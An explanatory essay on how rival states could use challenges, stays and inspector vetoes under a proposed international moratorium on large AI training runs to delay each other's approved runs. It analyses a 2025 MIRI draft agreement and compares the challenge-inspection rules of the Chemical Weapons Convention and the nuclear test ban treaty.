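# Strategic challenges to AI training exemptions and how to deter them

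## Why a state might challenge a rival's approved training run

A moratorium on AI training is an international agreement that bans training AI systems with more than a set amount of computation. Developers train a model by running data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and the amount of computation used is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Supporters of a moratorium want to halt work on the most capable systems, known as frontier AI, until people know how to make them safe. A total ban would also halt some work that most governments want, so a moratorium would probably allow exemptions, which permit particular training runs, or classes of runs, that the agreement would otherwise forbid.

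States that distrust each other would want a say in who gets a training exemption. A challenge is a formal request by one state to have another state's exemption reviewed, suspended or withdrawn. The right to file one is a safeguard, since a rival has good reason to check whether a medical research project hides a weapons programme, but a state could also use it to slow a competitor down.

No such regime exists, and the most detailed text for one is a 2025 draft agreement that no state has adopted. A moratorium would mean little without the United States and China. The two agreed in September 2026 to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that the channel was not yet working by mid-November. After meeting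 Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two sides also reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but no written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

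### Two rivals and a stay

Norland and Estria are two invented states that have joined a moratorium. Both have large AI industries, and each regards the other as its main competitor. Estria asks the treaty's reviewing body for an exemption to train a large model for drug design. The run would exceed the limit, but Estria offers to let inspectors watch it and promises to use the model only for biology. The body approves the request, and Estria's engineers set aside a data centre for five months and begin training.

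Two weeks later Norland files a challenge. It alleges that the training data contains far more computer code than a drug-design model needs, and that the finished model could help users break into foreign networks. Under the treaty, the filing triggers a stay, which suspends the contested activity while reviewers decide the challenge. The reviewers take three months. During that time, Estria's chips sit idle or run smaller jobs, and some of its researchers move to other projects. Then the reviewers reject the allegations and the run resumes.

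Norland lost the case but still gained from filing it. Its laboratories kept working for three months while Estria's were idle, and the ruling does not restore the time Estria lost.

A bad-faith challenge is one that a state files for the delay it causes, whether or not the state believes the accusation. Whether this challenge was in bad faith therefore depends on why Norland filed it. Norland's officials may have thought the allegation was nonsense or half believed it, but the reviewers receive the same document in either case.

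The stay causes most of the harm in this story, but without it an honest challenge could succeed too late to matter. If Norland is right but the ruling comes after the run has finished, the reviewers can forbid the model's use but cannot undo the training. A trained model is a set of numbers in a file, which its owner can copy in minutes.

### What a state gains from a case it expects to lose

Economists call this kind of conduct raising rivals' costs. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* traces the first formal model of it to Salop and Scheffman (1983). Their paper, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to earn the money back later. Predatory pricing is risky because the losses come at once and are heaviest for the largest seller, while the later gains may never arrive.

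A firm that raises its competitor's costs avoids most of this. It gains even if the competitor stays in business, because a competitor with higher costs is easier to compete against. It gains quickly, since the competitor cuts its output and the firm can raise its price or take a larger share of the market. It may also spend very little. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it, and they name government regulation in general as one way to raise rivals' costs. They judge the threat to raise a rival's costs more credible than a threat to cut prices, because the firm profits from carrying it out.

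The same reasoning applies to Norland. It can benefit from a challenge even if Estria does not abandon its run, and the benefit begins on the first day of the stay. To bring the challenge, Norland needs a legal team and a dossier. Even a review without a stay might do Estria some harm, much as an anti-dumping investigation can cut a foreign producer's sales before any ruling.

Their model also shows exactly when this strategy is profitable. A dominant firm faces many small competitors and can take a step that raises their costs and perhaps its own. The step is profitable if it raises the market price by more than it raises the dominant firm's average cost. A firm can therefore profit from a measure that raises its own costs too. They cite Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage contract, which raised the costs of small, labour-intensive firms more than those of large firms that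 relied on machinery. A state could use precedent in the same way. Suppose Norland persuades the reviewers to read the exemption for medical research very narrowly. The narrow reading binds Norland too, but if Estria has six such runs planned and Norland has one, Norland gains relative to Estria.

In the model, the more readily customers do without the product, the less the price rises and the less the dominant firm gains from its rivals' trouble. If demand is perfectly elastic, it gains nothing. Among states, the nearest equivalent to this limit is a third competitor. If Norland delays Estria and a third country takes the lead, Norland's effort has benefited that country instead. Bad-faith challenges should therefore be most tempting in a race between two states.

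The comparison between firms and states is imperfect in other ways. A state in an AI race wants a lead, which has no market price. Hviid and Olczak also point out that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which rise with every unit a firm makes. A stay is closer to a fixed cost, because Estria loses the time once and has no reason to train less afterwards, unless the prospect of more stays leads it to drop later projects altogether. The main point still applies to states, which can gain from a proceeding against a rival without winning it.

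The economics of litigation adds another motive. In a nuisance suit, the claimant sues so that the defendant will pay to settle. Suppose filing a hopeless claim costs $1,000 and the defendant must spend $10,000 on lawyers to get it dismissed. Settling for $5,000 is then cheaper for the defendant than winning. The claim has value, regardless of its merit, because it costs more to answer than to file.

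A challenge under a moratorium would have nuisance value whenever the stay harms the target more than it benefits the filer. Suppose Norland challenges Estria's training run, and each month of delay benefits Norland by 10 units and harms Estria by 20. Over three months, Norland gains 30 and Estria loses 60. Both states would then prefer any concession worth between 30 and 60 to the stay, so Norland can offer to withdraw in exchange for a trade licence, a vote in another forum or the end of Estria's own challenges. Such bargains would be hard to police. A state that withdraws before the ruling also escapes any penalty that depends on a ruling, unless the reviewers can still rule on abuse after a withdrawal.

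### The filing condition

It helps to put these motives and their costs into one expression. Leaving side-bargains out, a state that weighs only its own expected gains and losses will file a challenge if

sDv + pw > c + (1 − p)qF + rL

The left side is what the state expects to gain. The first term is the value of delay: the chance of a stay, times its length in months, times the value of each month. The second is the chance of winning times the value of winning. The right side contains the cost of filing, the penalty for abuse, and the harm from retaliation. The penalty applies only if the challenge fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the reviewers then judge it abusive.

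The values below are illustrative because nobody could measure them before a regime exists. The last column is for Sudmark, a third invented state that has no AI industry and gains nothing from Estria's delay. Sudmark has a serious worry about the run and some evidence for it.

| Symbol | Meaning | Norland | Sudmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | chance of a stay | 1 | 1 |
| D | months of delay | 3 | 3 |
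| v | value of each month of delay to the filer | 10 | 0 |
| p | chance of winning | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| w | value of winning | 100 | 100 |
| c | cost of filing | 1 | 1 |
| q | chance that reviewers call a failed challenge abusive | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| F | penalty for abuse | 50 | 50 |
| r | chance of retaliation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | cost of retaliation to the filer | 40 | 40 |

Norland expects to gain 30 from delay and 5 from its slim chance of winning, or 35 in all. It expects to lose 1 from filing, 4.75 from the penalty (0.95 × 0.1 × 50) and 20 from retaliation, or 25.75 in all. Because the expected gain is larger, Norland files. Without the value of delay, it would expect to gain only 5 and would not file.

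Sudmark expects to gain 25, all of it from the chance of being right. Its expected costs are 24.75, slightly lower than Norland's because Sudmark is less likely to lose. The gain exceeds the costs by 0.25, so Sudmark also files.

Two of these terms already have counterparts in US-China relations. The value of delay, v, depends on how much a government values a technical lead, and governments now openly say they value it highly. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argued in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that holds this view will place a high value on a three-month delay.

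The cost of retaliation, L, depends on what the rival can take away, and the retaliation need not come through the treaty. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists among the results of the two presidents' earlier meetings a US$30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and a trade truce that runs to 10 January 2027. The rival could readily retaliate by suspending either. The relationship is already touchy. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that two Chinese ministries objected when the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the new curbs among the threats to the détente.

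### Where the deterrents act

Treaty drafters have four obvious ways to discourage bad-faith challenges, and each of them changes a different part of the condition.

Cost-shifting makes a losing challenger pay the other side's costs or the reviewing body's. This adds a term to the right side, equal to those costs multiplied by the chance of losing. An evidentiary threshold is the amount of proof a challenger must supply before a review begins. It raises c, because evidence costs money to collect, and lowers s, because a filing rejected before review brings no stay. An abuse penalty is a sanction, such as a fine or the loss of the right to file, for a request that the reviewers find frivolous or improper. Its effect is captured by q and F. Reciprocity deters a challenger who expects the target to respond in kind, and is represented by the product rL.

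Drafters can also change the procedure itself by shortening the review. This would reduce D, the source of most of Norland's gain.

The condition shows how far each lever must move, with everything else held at the values above, before each state stops filing.

| What changes | Norland stops filing | Sudmark stops filing |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stay (D) | below about 2.1 months | never |
| Chance of a stay (s) | below about 0.69 | never |
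| Cost of filing (c) | above 10.25 | above 1.25 |
| Bill for the loser under cost-shifting | above about 9.7 | above about 0.3 |
| Penalty for abuse (F) | above about 147 | above about 53 |
| Cost of retaliation (L) | above 58.5 | above 40.5 |

If the reviewers decide in one month rather than three, Norland's gain falls from 35 to 15 and it no longer files a challenge. Sudmark still gains 25 and still files, because only Norland wants the delay that a shorter stay reduces.

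The other levers work badly here. Any penalty, fee or bill large enough to stop Norland would already have stopped Sudmark. This is partly because the example gives Sudmark a margin of only 0.25, so almost any of these would stop it. A state with stronger evidence or more at stake would challenge despite much larger penalties. But the "never" in the first two rows does not depend on the chosen numbers. A state whose v is zero gains nothing from D or s, so changing either cannot affect its decision as long as the value of winning stays the same.

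Without any stay, Estria's run might finish during the review, and the ruling would then protect Sudmark from much less. If that lowered the value of winning from 100 to 60, Sudmark's gain would drop to 15 and it would not file. Faster reviews are also more likely to miss real violations, because reviewers who have one month instead of three will examine less data and interview fewer engineers. In the condition, this lowers p for the honest state. At D = 1, Sudmark files only while its chance of winning stays above roughly 0.248, so even a small loss of accuracy would stop it from filing.

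An evidentiary threshold has a different weakness, because the state conducting a training run holds most of the facts about it. A challenger can see that a data centre draws a lot of power but not what the chips are computing, which is what a review is meant to find out. Any proof it does have may come from an intelligence source that it dare not reveal. A high threshold could therefore turn away the states with the best information, while a rich rival could meet it by hiring experts to write a long and plausible dossier.

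Reciprocity seems easy to use as a deterrent because the treaty does not have to provide for it. Retaliation accounts for 20 of the 25.75 units that Norland expects to lose, and without it Norland's margin would rise from 9.25 to 29.25. But a target can retaliate against an honest accuser as easily as against a dishonest one, and a small state that depends on Estria for trade has more to fear than Norland does. Reciprocity therefore protects powerful states from challenges better than it protects innocent ones.

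### The honest challenges that a penalty silences

Over-deterrence occurs when rules meant to stop dishonest challenges also discourage honest ones. It is the main objection to heavy penalties, and the example shows how it happens.

Raising F from 50 to 150 deters both states from challenging. Norland's expected cost rises to 35.25, just above its gain of 35, and Sudmark's rises from 24.75 to 32.25, against a gain of 25. But Sudmark's challenge had a one-in-four chance of exposing a run that should never have been permitted. Whether deterring it is worthwhile depends on how bad such a run would be. If the agreement is meant to prevent a catastrophe, delaying a drug-design model by a few months is a smaller loss than failing to catch such a run.

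An honest state has reason to fear a penalty for abuse because reviewers make mistakes and honest challenges often fail. Suppose that the reviewing body receives equal numbers of bad-faith challenges like Norland's and honest ones like Sudmark's. If 95 per cent of the bad-faith challenges and 75 per cent of the honest ones fail, about 44 per cent of all failures are honest. Failure alone is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Cost-shifting in its plain form fines every loser, so it treats honest and bad-faith challengers alike.

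A penalty works better if reviewers can tell abusive challenges from honest ones. The example gives both states the same q, a 10 per cent chance that a failed challenge counts as abuse, which assumes that reviewers cannot distinguish them at all. Suppose instead that reviewers wrongly find abuse in only 2 per cent of honest failures. With F at 150, Sudmark faces an expected penalty of 2.25 and a total cost of 23.25, so it files, while Norland still does not. Sudmark files as long as that error rate is below about 3.6 per cent. Drafters who want a large penalty therefore first need a way to identify abuse accurately. Better detection also allows a smaller penalty to deter equally well. If reviewers catch 30 per cent of Norland's failed challenges rather than 10, a penalty of 50 deters it as much as one of 150.

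Losing the right to file challenges is a harsher sanction than it looks. It deprives Norland of a source of future profit, as intended. But if Sudmark is sanctioned, it loses a safeguard, and other states lose the benefit of its scrutiny through no fault of their own.

Sudmark bears the whole burden of its challenge, but if it stops a dangerous run, every country benefits. Its w of 100 covers only its own share of that benefit. Honest states will therefore challenge less often than would be best for the world, even before a treaty adds any deterrent, and they may wait for someone else to go first. A delay-seeker like Norland doesn't have this problem, because it keeps most of what it gains.

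In one respect, however, the condition understates the incentive to challenge, because it treats a challenge as a single event. Nothing in the example stops Norland from filing again on new grounds when the first challenge fails. Each filing brings Norland a net 9.25, so it has reason to keep filing, and three in a row would hold up Estria's run for nine months. A limit on repeat filings against the same exemption would cap the total delay, and it would do Sudmark little harm unless new evidence turned up.

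### A state can want the delay and still be right

So far Norland has been cynical and Sudmark sincere, but real governments are usually both. An accuser's motive is separate from the merit of its accusation, which depends on whether the exempted run really breaks the rules. A reviewer who knows one can infer little about the other.

If Norland had better evidence, so that its chance of winning was 0.25, and nothing else changed, its gain would rise to 55, with 30 from delay and 25 from the prospect of winning. It would file even with a penalty of 150, and only a penalty above roughly 450 would stop it. Norland would still welcome the delay, but the designers of a sensible treaty should want this kind of challenge to be heard, because a quarter of such accusations are true.

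Mixed motives are already visible in the debate over slowing AI development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers pace their work, along with steps to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Beijing would probably weigh both the safety benefits and the competitive consequences of such a proposal. Weighing both is reasonable, because the safety argument can be sound even though the proposal also reflects a wish to stay ahead.

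Competitive motives can even be useful, because finding a violation takes analysts, satellites and people who understand training runs, and a rival will pay for these when a state with nothing at stake may not. If the treaty barred challenges from direct competitors, it would exclude the states most able to detect cheating, and a determined rival could still ask a friendly government to file in its place.

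For the same reason, it would be a mistake to punish motive alone. Under the filing condition, a state can be penalized only if its challenge fails, so a state that proves its accusation faces no penalty, even if it was glad to see its rival's chips go idle. After a failed challenge, the reviewers could ask whether Norland's officials wanted to slow Estria down, but they would rarely find a document that admits it, and often this would have been only part of the motive. They can more easily judge whether a competent government could have thought the evidence good enough to file, since the filing should contain most of what they need.

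## The 2025 draft superintelligence agreement and its vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the draft agreement. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. The draft has fifteen articles with commentary, and the authors call its numbers guesses.

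Under this draft, American and Chinese inspectors must both sign off before any sizeable training run can start, and the text does not require either to explain a refusal or answer by a certain date. Either country could therefore hold up a rival's run without filing a challenge. The formal challenge procedures themselves give a rival almost no way to stop a run.

### Which runs need permission

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need no permission. A stricter limit of 10^23 applies to post-training, which is further training of an existing model. All training of models older than the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer could not avoid the ban by training an old model much further.

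These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its developer would need an exemption to train it again. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. The authors set the ceiling below the level at which they expect danger, partly because better algorithms could get more out of the same computation.

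A training run that needs approval could also be very short. The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. A set of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach the upper threshold in under 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in just over a day. A three-month wait for permission could therefore last many times longer than the training itself in a large data centre.

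### Two signatures

Under Article IV, a state seeking approval for a training run first reports it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, and hands over all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The agency's staff may examine the data under supervision and can refuse the run if they do not get enough access. Inspectors representing the United States and China then check at the training facility that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Training may start once both have approved in writing, but either "may withhold approval or require modifications."

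The inspectors must compare the code with the list, but Article IV does not limit them to that comparison, and a developer whose code passes has no right to a signature. The text names nobody who could overrule a refusal. Negotiators could add rules in an annex, and the draft leaves many details to annexes that have not been written, but Article IV calls for an annex only on how to monitor runs after approval.

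An inspector can therefore delay a run without refusing it. A Chinese inspector could ask for one modification to an American run, then another, then more time to read the code. An inspector with a real worry about the run might do the same.

The obstructed state could complain under Article XI, which covers disputes. Its rival would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, but could correctly answer that Article IV allows it to withhold approval. The complaint would then go to the Executive Council, the governing body, which acts by consensus and initially has two members, the United States and China. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but neither member would be neutral in a dispute between them.

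The signature rule covers every country that joins. A French or Indian laboratory planning a run of 10^23 FLOP would need approval from the United States and China, but its own government could not block American or Chinese runs by withholding a signature. The Council can admit new members, but a seat brings only a vote and a veto over the technical body. Article IV reserves the inspectors' signatures for the United States and China.

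### Vetoes over exemptions and methods

Some of the most valuable exemptions would need a further decision by the technical body, which may authorise carveouts for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A carveout can permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that the technical body will approve a smaller one. But any Council member can veto any decision of the technical body, so China and the United States could each block the other's carveouts.

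Even a carveout that survives the veto might not be enough to let training begin. The presumption of approval applies to the technical body, while Article IV requires the two inspectors' signatures for every run above 10^22 FLOP. Read literally, the agreement would still require both signatures for a cancer-research model with a carveout. This may not be intended, since it would leave the presumption with little effect, but the text does not rule it out.

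A Council member could obstruct training more broadly through the list of approved techniques. The technical body maintains the list, again subject to veto, and runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only the techniques on it. By keeping one method off the list, a member could stop every large project that depends on that method. The member would lose the method too, but it would still gain an advantage over a rival that relied on it more.

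The draft's closest equivalent to a stay is the technical body's power to pause a run, or a whole class of runs, when monitoring finds worrying capabilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the technical body considers it safe to continue. A rival cannot trigger a pause just by filing a request, and the United States could veto a pause on an American run. States outside the Council have no veto. If the technical body paused a Japanese run and later found it harmless, either power could veto the decision to let it resume.

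### Why the formal challenge is the weaker tool

The draft allows any state to request a challenge inspection of another, a procedure modelled on that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the consensus of the Council. The host country must then open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both states have approved. Each country can be inspected this way at most 20 times a year, unless the Council changes the limit by consensus.

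The Council decides by consensus, and no rule makes a member recuse itself when it is the suspect, so each member can block an inspection of its own facilities. As long as the Council's only members are the United States and China, neither can force an inspection on the other, however good the evidence. Article X also does not suspend training while the Council considers a request or inspectors visit. A challenge inspection is therefore nearly useless for delaying a training run in either country, and just as weak against a real violation there.

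In addition to inspections, the draft agreement relies on each power to check on the other with its own satellites and intelligence services. It also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered. This should make cheating harder, but each government also learns which training runs the other has declared and what they are for, so an official who wanted to obstruct one could pick the project that matters most.

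A state needs even less to raise a concern under Article XI. It can point to an "ambiguous situation" without attaching any evidence, but the target only has to reply, and its chips keep running. The five-day limit is meant mainly to persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they use force, rather than to protect developers. Article XII lets states sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort against a rival that is close to building superintelligence.

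None of the fifteen articles charges or penalises a state for an unfounded request. The closest provision is Article III, which requires Council members to fund the regular budget on a scale that the Council sets. The United States and China would therefore pay for the technical body's reviews no matter who requested them, and a third state could make any number of requests at no charge.

The draft penalizes misuse only when it involves force. If the Council finds that an attack on another country's AI facilities was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions or require the attacker to give up AI hardware, but an attacker with a seat on the Council could withhold consensus. The draft protects whistleblowers only if they report in good faith and with credible information, but it sets no such condition for a state that raises a concern or an inspector who withholds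 a signature.

Withholding a signature thus takes almost no resources and risks no penalty, so retaliation is the only sizable deterrent in the filing condition. The United States and China could easily retaliate in kind, since each needs the other's approval for its own runs. How well this restrains them depends on how much each has at stake. If American developers had ten valuable runs awaiting approval and Chinese developers had two, China could refuse all ten, have both of its own refused in return, and still lose less than the United States.

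### An international agency, or no agency at all

MIRI's researchers did not initially propose a veto for each power. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, August 2025) proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the ban on large training runs. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a halt, has a full treaty text along these lines, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an older and much shorter proposal. All three ban training above 10^24 FLOP but differ in who makes the decisions.

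| | MIRI draft (November 2025) | Book version (2025) | Miotti (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves runs below the ban | US and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | an international agency | each state, under its own rules |
| Time limit for an answer | none | 30 days, which the agency can extend | none in the treaty |
| Exemptions from the ban | technical body decides, any Council member can veto | two-thirds vote of a 15-member Council | none |
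| Who orders a challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | Council, by majority | no procedure yet |

In the version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a developer can start training if the agency has not responded within 30 days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, which weakens the rule considerably. But a state can appeal "excessive delays" to the agency's Director or to the Council, and neither the United States nor China controls the decision. The Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones. If all 15 members voted, a state would need five allies to block a carveout. It also could not shield its own sites from inspection, because Article X lets a majority order one.

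The agency would also keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation. A government that does not know about a run cannot single it out for obstruction, but it also cannot have its own experts check it. Two governments that suspect each other of cheating would have to place a lot of trust in a new international body to notice what their own experts might have caught.

Copying the 30-day rule into the November draft would help less than it seems to. Automatic approval after 30 days would stop an inspector from blocking a request by not answering, but the inspector could still refuse it without good reason. To prevent that, the drafters would also need a reviewer who could overturn groundless refusals. The international agency was the most obvious candidate, but MIRI's researchers replaced its decision with two national ones.

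Miotti avoids the problem by leaving out almost everything a rival could misuse. His treaty has no exemptions from its ban. Below the ban's threshold, down to 10^21 FLOP, each state regulates its own developers, who must show that they follow safeguards such as security rules, risk assessments and outside audits. States settle disputes by negotiation and would create an enforcement agency only through later talks. A government that suspects dangerous development must report it to the UN Security Council, but reporting it doesn't suspend anything. Each country therefore has to rely on the other's regulators, at least until the parties negotiate a way for independent evaluators to investigate. Rivals might sign such a treaty quickly, but they would have little way of knowing whether anyone was complying.

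### What ninety days is worth

In the November draft, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped work on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If American frontier work stopped for 90 days while Chinese work continued, the American lead would shrink to about three months, and an equal delay on the Chinese side would extend it to about nine. The estimate dates from 2025 and is based on a public comparison of models from different countries, so it can give only a rough idea of the stakes.

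The draft also cites research showing that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer whose methods were 90 days out of date would need roughly 30 per cent more computation to match a competitor that had kept working. In an open race, a government would have good reason to want its rival to lose those 90 days.

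Delaying a training run matters less under a moratorium, because the moratorium stops both countries from advancing the frontier. A run that needs only the two inspectors' approval stays below 10^24 FLOP, and both countries have already trained larger models, so a three-month delay does not change which country leads. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. If those restrictions work, a developer's methods will not become more outdated during the delay.

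The developer would not lose much computing power either. The draft allows data centres to keep running existing models, so the chips could earn money in the meantime. A run at the ceiling uses about 11,700 chip-days on H100s. At 2025 prices, and assuming a chip lasts four years, that is roughly $250,000 worth of hardware, not counting electricity and staff. The larger loss is three months without the finished model. The delay could matter a great deal to a carmaker or drug company with a foreign competitor, and to patients waiting for a treatment, but it would hardly alter the balance of power.

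A medical training run of 10^25 FLOP, allowed by a carveout, would be one of the few lawful ways to train a model above the ban's limit, and the engineers who completed it would gain experience that their rivals lack. That experience would be worth most if the moratorium ended. The paper proposing the agreement acknowledges that it might fail, for example if a member state runs a secret project or a country outside the agreement builds its own systems. A government that expects the halt to last for decades gains little strategically from blocking such a run, whereas one that expects the race to restart next year gains much more. Bad-faith vetoes would therefore be most tempting when confidence in the agreement was already falling.

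The authors estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up. Fear of losing the lead to a third country would therefore do little to restrain either power.

### The case for letting each power refuse

The commentary on Article IV explains the thresholds and the inspectors' access to data, but not why two signatures are required. The reason has to be inferred from what Scher and colleagues write about the agreement as a whole. In their account, the United States and China lead the field, no agreement can work without both, and neither trusts the other, so each would want to verify the other's compliance through its own analysis. Scher and colleagues therefore designed the Council and the parallel national checks to reassure both countries while taking as little autonomy as possible from either. They also argue that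 the agreement can adapt faster if few parties have to consent to a change.

On this view, a text without vetoes might be fairer but would never come into force. It is hard to imagine the United States or China letting a majority of a 15-member council approve a rival's training run if its own experts thought the run could lead to superintelligence. The proposal also treats even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as unacceptable, and lists the loss of beneficial AI among its drawbacks. It makes sense to let either side stop a run if a wrong refusal deprives the world of a useful product but a wrong approval could contribute to a catastrophe.

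This is a strong argument for letting each power refuse, but a much weaker one for letting it refuse without giving reasons. An inspector who had to give written reasons within 30 days could still say no, so both countries would keep the assurance that the veto provides. The reasons would also leave a record. If China rejected 15 American medical training runs in a row, and the technical body's staff found nothing wrong with any of them, other governments could see the pattern and the United States could justify a response in kind. The requirement would be awkward for an honest inspector acting on secret intelligence, but a short statement naming the suspect code or data would often be enough.

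The authors have reasons to worry about groundless refusals. They count on access to monitored AI chips to attract countries and keep them in the agreement, and their notes on checking how states use those chips warn that governments may be less willing to take part in a system they think unfair. A power that could never get a signature would have less reason to stay. But the draft requires a departing state to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so it would be much easier to stay and stop signing the other side's approvals.

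## Inspection requests under the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties

The MIRI draft took its challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since April 1997. Under Article IX of the convention, any member state can demand that international inspectors visit any place in another member's territory. Members must not abuse this right, and a council of states can stop an abusive request or bill the state that made it. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (1996) has a similar procedure with heavier penalties for abuse. No state has ever been penalized for a bad-faith request under either treaty.

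### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements the convention. Its Executive Council has 41 member states, elected from five regional groups, and its Director-General heads the staff who carry out inspections.

A state that doubts another's compliance can first ask it for an explanation, which is due within ten days. Members disagree about whether this step is compulsory. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2019 article by Greengarden, then a law student, reports that China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before it requests an inspection. The European Union replies that the negotiators weakened the treaty's wording from "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible". If consultation were compulsory,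 a guilty state could use the weeks of correspondence to move its chemicals.

The request must identify the site, explain the suspected violation and include the information behind the suspicion. The Director-General checks that it is complete and, if it isn't, helps the requesting state to correct it. Preparations then begin at once. Article IX forbids "unfounded" requests, but nobody has to find the evidence convincing before the inspectors set out.

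The Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three-quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. That means 31 votes out of 41, so any 11 members can prevent the Council from stopping an inspection by voting for the inspection, abstaining or staying away. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. If both sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote but 31 votes are still required, so nine members are enough to prevent it.

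Diplomats call this a red-light rule, because the inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it. The Council's discussions must not delay the inspectors.

The accused state learns of the request at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It can then negotiate over the boundary of the inspected site, and if the two sides cannot agree within 72 hours, the boundary it proposed becomes final. It may also shield equipment and documents unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after landing before they enter the site, and they can stay for 84 hours unless the host agrees to more (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2003). Without the host's consent to an extension, the visit therefore lasts at most about eight days. Article IX does not require the accused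 factory to stop working in the meantime.

After the visit, the Council reviews the inspectors' report. It considers whether the accused state broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it must "examine whether" the accuser should bear any of the cost. This is the only penalty in Article IX, and the Council need not impose it.

The article also has a gap for the most obvious abuse. If the Council blocks a request as frivolous within the first 12 hours, all action on that request ends, and the article sets no charge for making it. A state would therefore risk a bill only if the Council let its request proceed.

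### Thirty votes to start one

The test ban treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, and its inspections are meant to establish whether an explosion took place. It is not in force because Article XIV requires ratification by 44 listed states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, and several, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its penalties have therefore never been applied, though governments negotiated them in detail.

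The test ban treaty's negotiators argued for a long time over whether to use a red-light rule like the one for chemical weapons or a green-light rule, under which no inspection could begin until the Council approved it. The treaty requires at least 30 of the Council's 51 members to approve an inspection, which is more than a simple majority but less than the two-thirds that some states had sought. *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty from the American side, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, describes this result as a compromise that allowed the negotiators to finish the treaty.

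Suppose 15 members of either Council believe an accusation and everyone else thinks it abusive. The inspection would go ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the other 26 members could not reach the 31 votes needed to block it. Under the test ban treaty, the request would fall 15 votes short of approval. A state with 22 dependable allies on the test ban Council could never be inspected, whatever the evidence against it.

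The Council must decide within 96 hours whether to approve an inspection. The accused state has up to 72 of those hours to explain itself, so a quick and convincing answer could make an inspection unnecessary. If the Council approves, the inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They can stay for 60 days, and possibly 70 more. The Council can end the visit by majority vote after the inspectors' first report, which is due within 25 days.

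Under the test ban treaty, an inspection request must rest on data from the International Monitoring System, on a state's own technical intelligence, or on both. The monitoring system uses seismic, underwater and atmospheric sensors to detect explosions, and it tests the air for radioactive particles. Every member can see the data, so a small country with no spy satellites could file a well-supported request without revealing a secret source. No comparable network exists for AI training.

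If the Council rejects a request because it is frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it must decide whether to punish the accuser. It can make the accuser repay what the treaty's staff spent on preparations. It can also temporarily suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. FAS notes that the Council can impose these measures without asking the full conference of member states.

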